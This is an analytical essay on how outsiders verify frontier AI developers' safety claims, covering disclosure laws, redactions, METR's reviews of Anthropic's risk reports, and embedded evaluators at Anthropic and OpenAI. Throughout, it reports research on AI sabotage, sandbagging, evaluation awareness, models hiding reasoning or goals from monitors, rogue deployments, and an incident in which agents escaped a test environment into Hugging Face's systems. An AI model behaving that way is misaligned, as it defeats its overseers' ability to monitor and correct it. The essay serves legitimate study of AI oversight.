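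Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts these summaries from public records requests because the legislature believed the information could threaten public safety.

Even a document that the law makes public can be hard for outsiders to use as a check on a company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of describing it.

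Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but a promise only to consider a measure is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The law may help, since large developers now have to publish a reason within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague framework could still be careful in practice.

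### What the law requires anyone to audit

In September 2026 California added two laws about outside auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI models. In a statement on its signing, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first framework of its kind in the country. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

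The public would not necessarily see the results of an audit either. Each recognised organisation has to submit an annual report about its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require the report to include findings about particular models. The organisation can redact the report on the same grounds as a developer under SB 53 and, like the developer, must keep the original for five years. A company may pay for its own audit at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

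SB 813 gives companies one incentive to volunteer for an audit, because it might strengthen their defence if someone sues over harm caused by their AI system. The court can take the audit into account, though the audit doesn't decide the case. The plaintiff might also use the lawsuit to examine how good the audit was.

The second bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The law may also prohibit auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, as the March 2026 version of the bill did (AGORA, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*). Such a rule makes companies more willing to open their records, but it can also prevent an auditor from warning the public.

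New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In April 2026 AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, endorsed an Illinois bill, HB 4705/SB 3261. Transformer describes the bill as building on the California and New York laws by verifying whether companies comply with their own safety policies. That would address the main weakness of a published framework, which is that readers can't tell whether the company follows it.

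In the European Union, more of the evidence goes to a regulator, which may see material that the public does not. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Developers of the riskiest models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish theirs. The code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce a risk, and companies can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken their safeguards.

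The White House has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it isn't legally enforceable, so nobody could use it to force a company to show its auditor a failed safeguard test.

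### Does the case for withholding hold up?

The argument for keeping evidence private needs three premises: publishing the evidence would do harm, no summary could inform readers without doing the same harm, and the public loses little by not seeing it. If all three are true, the developer should withhold it. Each premise can be true of one part of a test and false of another.

The first premise is convincing for the NNSA's risk indicators, because a person who knew which signs the filter detects could try to word a question to avoid them. It is also convincing for a working jailbreak, but only until the developer fixes the problem, as the account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws shows. It is weak for information that anyone can already find. SB 53 applies the same logic to AI models, since it doesn't count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the information is publicly available in a substantially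 similar form elsewhere.

Disclosing trade secrets mainly harms the company rather than the public. Confidentiality may still be justified, since companies would invest less in safeguards if competitors could copy them for free. But a developer that cites public safety should have to show that disclosure would endanger the public, not just reduce the company's market share.

Error rates could help an attacker a little. If the nuclear filter misses 5.2% of dangerous prompts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 13 different prompts has a 50% chance of getting at least one past it, because

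1 − 0.948¹³ ≈ 0.50.

But the same person should expect the filter to flag about 12 of the 13. If the developer investigates flagged accounts, the attacker is more likely to be caught than to make much progress. Anthropic and the NNSA evidently thought the rate was safe to publish.

That decision also counts against the second premise. The two organisations found a way to disclose something about the filter without revealing what makes a nuclear question dangerous. More could be disclosed without explaining how to build a weapon. They could have given the exact numbers of harmless and dangerous prompts and said whether the final test used new ones. Anthropic could also publish how many real conversations the filter flags each month and how many of those its staff judge dangerous.

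Readers can't judge from a summary percentage, however, whether the artificial prompts resemble what a real weapons programme would ask. Someone with the right knowledge has to read the prompts. The NNSA has read them, but it also helped build the filter, much as Apollo Research helped develop the training that it evaluated. A team from a national laboratory that had no part in the project could read the same prompts and publish a short verdict. STREAM already allows a statement from an independent body in place of sensitive details.

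Whether the third premise holds depends on what is missing. Most people couldn't judge a technical question about nuclear weapons, so they lose little by not seeing the prompts. In the GPT-5.5 case, the missing evidence was about whether the final safeguards worked, which is what the public needed to know. The loss is also greater when the developer has an interest in the outcome and nobody else has seen the material.

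The first and third premises sometimes conflict. Anthropic disclosed that the nuclear filter was monitoring "a percentage of Claude traffic" but not the percentage itself. If the filter checked every conversation and performed as well as in the test, it would catch 94.8% of the dangerous ones. If it checked half, it would catch about 47%, and other safeguards would have to catch the rest. Attackers would like to know the percentage, but without it the public can't tell how much protection the filter provides. Anthropic could give the exact figure to the NNSA and publish only whether it is above some level, such as 90%. That would tell attackers very little if coverage is high, and if it is low, the company would have a good reason to raise it before publishing.

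## Outside review of a developer's own report

A redacted report is easier to trust if an outsider has read the missing passages. In a confirmatory review, the developer gives an outside evaluator the full report, often with supporting material, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this from robustness testing, in which outsiders use their own methods. In a confirmatory review, the evaluator may rerun some of the developer's tests or only read and ask questions. The forum warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work, so an evaluator who only reads them may not learn how it performs under stress.

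METR has published several such reviews of Anthropic's reports. They are about how likely Anthropic's models are to help cause a catastrophe, not how much a particular safety intervention reduces harm. But Anthropic's case depends partly on interventions such as safety training and monitoring, and a reviewer could use the same method to check a claim about an intervention's effect.

### The pilot review of 2025

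Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for when Anthropic's policy might require one. It covers nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It also makes the general claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

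An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process, which took about ten weeks. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included the passages Anthropic planned to remove and their replacements. It also shared a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and its internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early checkpoint.

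METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the reviewer needs to make but can't easily check. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. A confirmed item is a company attestation, a formal statement of fact that an outside evaluator can cite. One of the ten items was that nobody had modified the model in a way that would silently weaken the abilities under assessment. Another was that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test during training. A third was that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be on its own. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

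To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review, and that person's account didn't substantially contradict the checklist.

METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had reported wrongdoing related to the report. Another was Anthropic's checklist answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. In response, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

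METR had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4, and couldn't directly verify them. Effective compute is the amount of computing used, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

For each of 16 claims in the report, METR rated the reasoning, the information provided and its own level of agreement. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR found problems, but none serious enough to make it reject the report's main conclusion.

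An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without changing the main conclusion. Some of the 12 published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were not in the published version. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of them but doesn't list which.

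Two of the three remaining significant issues were about how well Anthropic could detect bad motives. METR thought Opus 4 might have such motives without writing about them in its reasoning, and that evaluation awareness might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed for. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR still considered the overall risk low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review, though not with every concern, and published without waiting to settle the remaining disputes.

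### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions, without revealing what was in them. METR used four tests:

- Scope: what kind of material has the developer removed, and how much?
- Justification: do the reasons given publicly fit the material?
- Balance: is there a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
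- Materiality: does the missing material matter to any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR used the same tests in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Relatively small redactions about training, differences between models and internal research, each marked in the text | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
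| Justification | METR agreed that the material was commercially sensitive or could aid misuse | Broadly accurate, but one passage labelled intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and a "public safety" label should also have mentioned operational security |
| Balance | Reasonable, since publication would have added little or done harm | Reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
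| Materiality | Only the compute estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to METR's assessment | The redacted material had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The materiality test is worded too narrowly because it covers only disagreements. In the pilot, the redacted material that mattered helped persuade METR that Anthropic was right. Readers also need to know when a reviewer's agreement rests partly on evidence they can't see. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information, and the final report at least disclosed that METR had received a compute estimate.

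The tests also apply only to text that Anthropic removed from the report. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered many questions privately with information that had never been in the report, and METR didn't assess whether that information should have been public. METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence. In one case, it dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but readers don't get the explanation.

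### Why the early 2026 reviews have two versions

Anthropic (2026) published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, and METR began its official review the next day, so this time the public could read the report before the review. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. In its account of the process, METR doesn't mention an assurance checklist or staff interviews.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Of the 15 claims it rated, it agreed with ten and mostly agreed with four. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR was again concerned about evaluation awareness. It also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that the assessment might have missed more.

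One disputed claim concerned a safety intervention. Anthropic had changed its training to give the model a more clearly specified positive character and considered the changes largely effective. METR mostly agreed but thought the examples of misbehaviour were hard to reconcile with that claim. It recommended finding out whether alignment scores were improving because of general training or narrow fixes for particular problems. It also suggested reserving some tests that nobody would use to improve the model, much as Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents.

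METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR wrote a second review of it that dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covered the report as METR originally received it. The second covered changes that Anthropic hadn't yet made public. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections the revision resolved. The issue counts in the pilot review didn't show this.

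METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

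Five of the 16 employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so an accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Given only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the months that people had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It helps to rate the evidence and the conclusion separately, because a single verdict of "agree" would have hidden that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

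This review also has two versions. The first covers the report as it stood on 27 April, and the second takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR again recommends the first. The first version's summary includes a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented the survey. The second version's summary lists no issue with the presentation of evidence and mentions the expected correction only in a footnote, so someone who read only that summary could easily miss Anthropic's mistake.

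The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. METR also received extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

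### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded can fully automate its research staff's work or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The report must also be so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether the second condition applies.

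Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

The first condition may soon apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a later post on Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic's models have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If Anthropic agrees, it will have to get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers those models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November to publish the company's own analysis of where it stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating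 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A compulsory review would give the reviewer stronger rights. Anthropic would have to share the whole report apart from anything it must withhold for legal reasons, and the reviewer could publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both early 2026 reviews and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. It didn't use that right, and METR reports that the only redaction in these three reviews was the rewording of one minor issue.

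### How much a reviewer has to take on trust

The main objection to these reviews is that the reviewer depends on what the developer supplies. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR conceded after the pilot that it had to assume good faith on many points and that a developer could game the process.

A reviewer can use a developer's own material to challenge its claims. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and told it about the missing answer, and METR used both to show that the evidence was weak. But in its March review, METR had repeated Anthropic's error about the same survey, writing that all five employees had changed their answers. METR corrected this only after Anthropic shared more information.

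A reviewer's questions can also lead a developer to find its own honest mistakes, as happened with the chain of thought in the pilot. But a company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little chance of noticing.

Interviews are better protection against a false answer, provided there are enough of them. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would admit it. One interview with a randomly chosen employee would expose the falsehood 10% of the time, while 22 interviews would do so about 90% of the time, because

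1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

METR managed one interview in the pilot, and people who volunteer to be interviewed aren't a random sample.

A reviewer can bring evidence of its own. METR's tests and the public record of Opus 4.6 didn't depend on Anthropic's account, and they determined METR's view on automated research. But a model has no public record before its release, and a model that a company uses only internally never has one. For those models, the reviewer has to rely much more on the developer.

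Giving the reviewer more access reduces that dependence, but it can make readers depend more on the reviewer. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR did its own investigation instead of reviewing Anthropic's argument, and it saw far more internal data than in the pilot. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to trust its judgement.

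## Access and independence of invited evaluators

How much an evaluator can see is separate from how freely it can act. In October 2026, METR learned a great deal about Anthropic, but the public saw only part of the evidence.

Access means what the evaluator can use: the model, its internals (such as activations), company documents, staff and time. Independence depends on who chooses the question, who controls the conclusions, who pays and who can stop publication. In the invented filter test, an evaluator with good access could switch the filter off, read the transcripts, ask engineers about earlier tests and spend a month on attacks. An independent evaluator could decide to test requests about fraud instead of weapons, and could publish a bad result without anyone's permission.

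Evaluators can have access without independence, or the reverse. A developer's own safety researchers have nearly all the access but little independence, since their employer sets their tasks, pays them and approves their papers. An outsider with an ordinary account can test whatever they like and publish the results the same day, but has limited access and can't, for example, turn off the safety filter.

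An invited evaluator who lacks access or independence can produce a falsely reassuring report. An evaluator who reports no problems may have been unable to look for them, or may have found one that the developer wouldn't let them publish.

### Scales for access and for assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. White-box access covers everything, including activations and the ability to retrain the model.

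Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". An evaluator who also gets log-probabilities can read the 0.1% probability of "yes" from one request. Log-probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

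| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They designed the levels partly to clarify the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves in practice. In their view, the code's phrase "best practice" corresponds to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" processes to AL3. On this reading, a company could truthfully claim to follow best practice while offering only AL1, the lowest of the three levels.

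The access levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and fit tests of interventions less well. For an intervention, which versions of a system the evaluator can test often matters more than how closely they can inspect one version. Black-box access is enough to measure a filter's effect if the developer lets the evaluator switch the filter off. To measure the effect of safety training, the evaluator also needs a checkpoint from before the training, so white-box access to the finished model may not be enough.

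Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and that someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. They recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more as a whole. At AAL-3, they take still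 less for granted. At AAL-4, they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. So for now, even a good audit that found the hypothetical filter works would rely on the unstated assumption that the company showed the auditors the same filter its customers get.

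### Testing in the weeks before a release

Until recently, developers mostly invited evaluators to test a nearly finished model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which asked companies about their terms for evaluators, one developer lists METR, Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute and Pattern Labs, a cybersecurity evaluator, among its testers. It paid private consultants in some cases, but their pay didn't depend on what they found. That removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, though consultants might still want to please it in the hope of getting more work.

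The survey also asked for the highest level of technical access that any evaluator had received, with the ordinary product with its filters on as the lowest option. This wording favours the companies, because a developer that let only one of its ten evaluators turn off the filters would give the same answer as one that let all ten do so.

Access varied in both depth and duration. According to the institute's 2025 table of pre-release testing, OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5 a helpful-only model and access without filters. Anthropic gave Apollo and the AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The AI Security Institute later needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a week can be long enough to find a flaw, but it is rarely long enough to support a claim that no others remain.

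In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their in-house tests on the other's public models, then released their findings in parallel (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people cause harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. They used simulated situations with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off, so the results describe the models better than they describe the products.

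Each company chose its own questions and methods and wrote its own report, but had little more access to the other's models than customers did. A competitor has a reason to look for faults, which makes any praise more believable. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The exercise compared different models, so it couldn't show how much any one safety intervention had changed a model's behaviour.

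### Four companies and a silent way out

METR negotiated more access and independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly could start small ones, but couldn't make them very robust against security and monitoring.

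METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on the veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews that spring.

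METR discloses that the companies kept other protections. Any company could leave the pilot without the public knowing, until it had approved information for the report. Suppose six companies join such a pilot and the two with the worst monitoring leave. The published report would cover four companies and look reassuring, and outsiders could not tell that six had joined. This is selective reporting that omits whole companies instead of single tests. Even if no company leaves, the option to do so gives each one some leverage, because an evaluator who pushes too hard may lose a participant.

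Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report therefore mostly have a general assurance that, except where METR noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's own reports, it commented on what Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were accurate.

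METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but it creates a bias if equally weak flattering claims would have stayed in. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the silent exit and how readily it objected to redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them.

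### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

An evaluator who gets only the finished model can't examine what happened earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

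Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because evaluation awareness can make a model's answers misleading.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried this in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They found faults in the company's monitoring but had not verified the repairs.

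A separate investigation shows how short such visits can be. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six.

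The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them. They already had more material than they could read in that time, so more documents wouldn't have helped. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong.

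### What Anthropic gave METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Reuters reports in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

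On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

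METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it had to remove. Redactions in these categories can still cover a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

METR has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

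| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named in the reports |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

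In this system, evaluators with more access also have more independence, although the two don't have to go together. An evaluator with narrow access has less confidential information to leak, so a veto over publication is harder to justify in the lowest tier than in the highest, where Anthropic has given it up. Dangerous biological details might justify redacting parts of SecureBio's review, but not controlling whether SecureBio can publish it.

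Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams, and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank inspectors also have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, six people who stay for months can follow up questions that three people with six days would have to drop.

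### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators. Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit that researches and tests model behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that evaluators get some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

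| Evaluator | Subject | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
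| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests may have missed; a later assessment of its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One report, after any redactions and without results on internal-only models |

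(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)

The agreements give these evaluators different kinds of freedom. METR can set its own priorities and methods, but only within the one run. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. The scope of METR's assessment of the monitors was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) described the programme.

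Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the pilot's conditions. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

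Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because concern about internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The board committee would still learn of a problem and could act on it.

Apollo's access could be especially useful for checking safety interventions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise of selected checkpoints and "training intervention records". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can also send requests to intermediate checkpoints. If these include one from just before a round of safety training and one from just after it, Apollo could itself measure the effect of that training, which an outsider with only the released model cannot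 do without an earlier checkpoint for comparison.

### Redactions and statements by staff

Apollo will publish one report on whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

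The rule protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. If Apollo found evidence in confidential training data that a round of training had made a model more deceptive, it could publish the finding, but OpenAI could have the data removed. Other researchers would then have to trust Apollo, much as readers of an ordinary system card have to trust the developer.

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ran a safety test four times and reported only the best result. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still publish it if it finds the four runs in the records it can see. Otherwise, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that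 limits Apollo's conclusions.

The rule is defensible because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and an attestation makes OpenAI responsible for the answer. Apollo can also reveal a refusal, which discourages OpenAI from refusing. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist during its 2025 review of the company's report, so Apollo's terms are an improvement in that respect. But they let OpenAI keep a true and important fact private if the only evidence is what an employee said.

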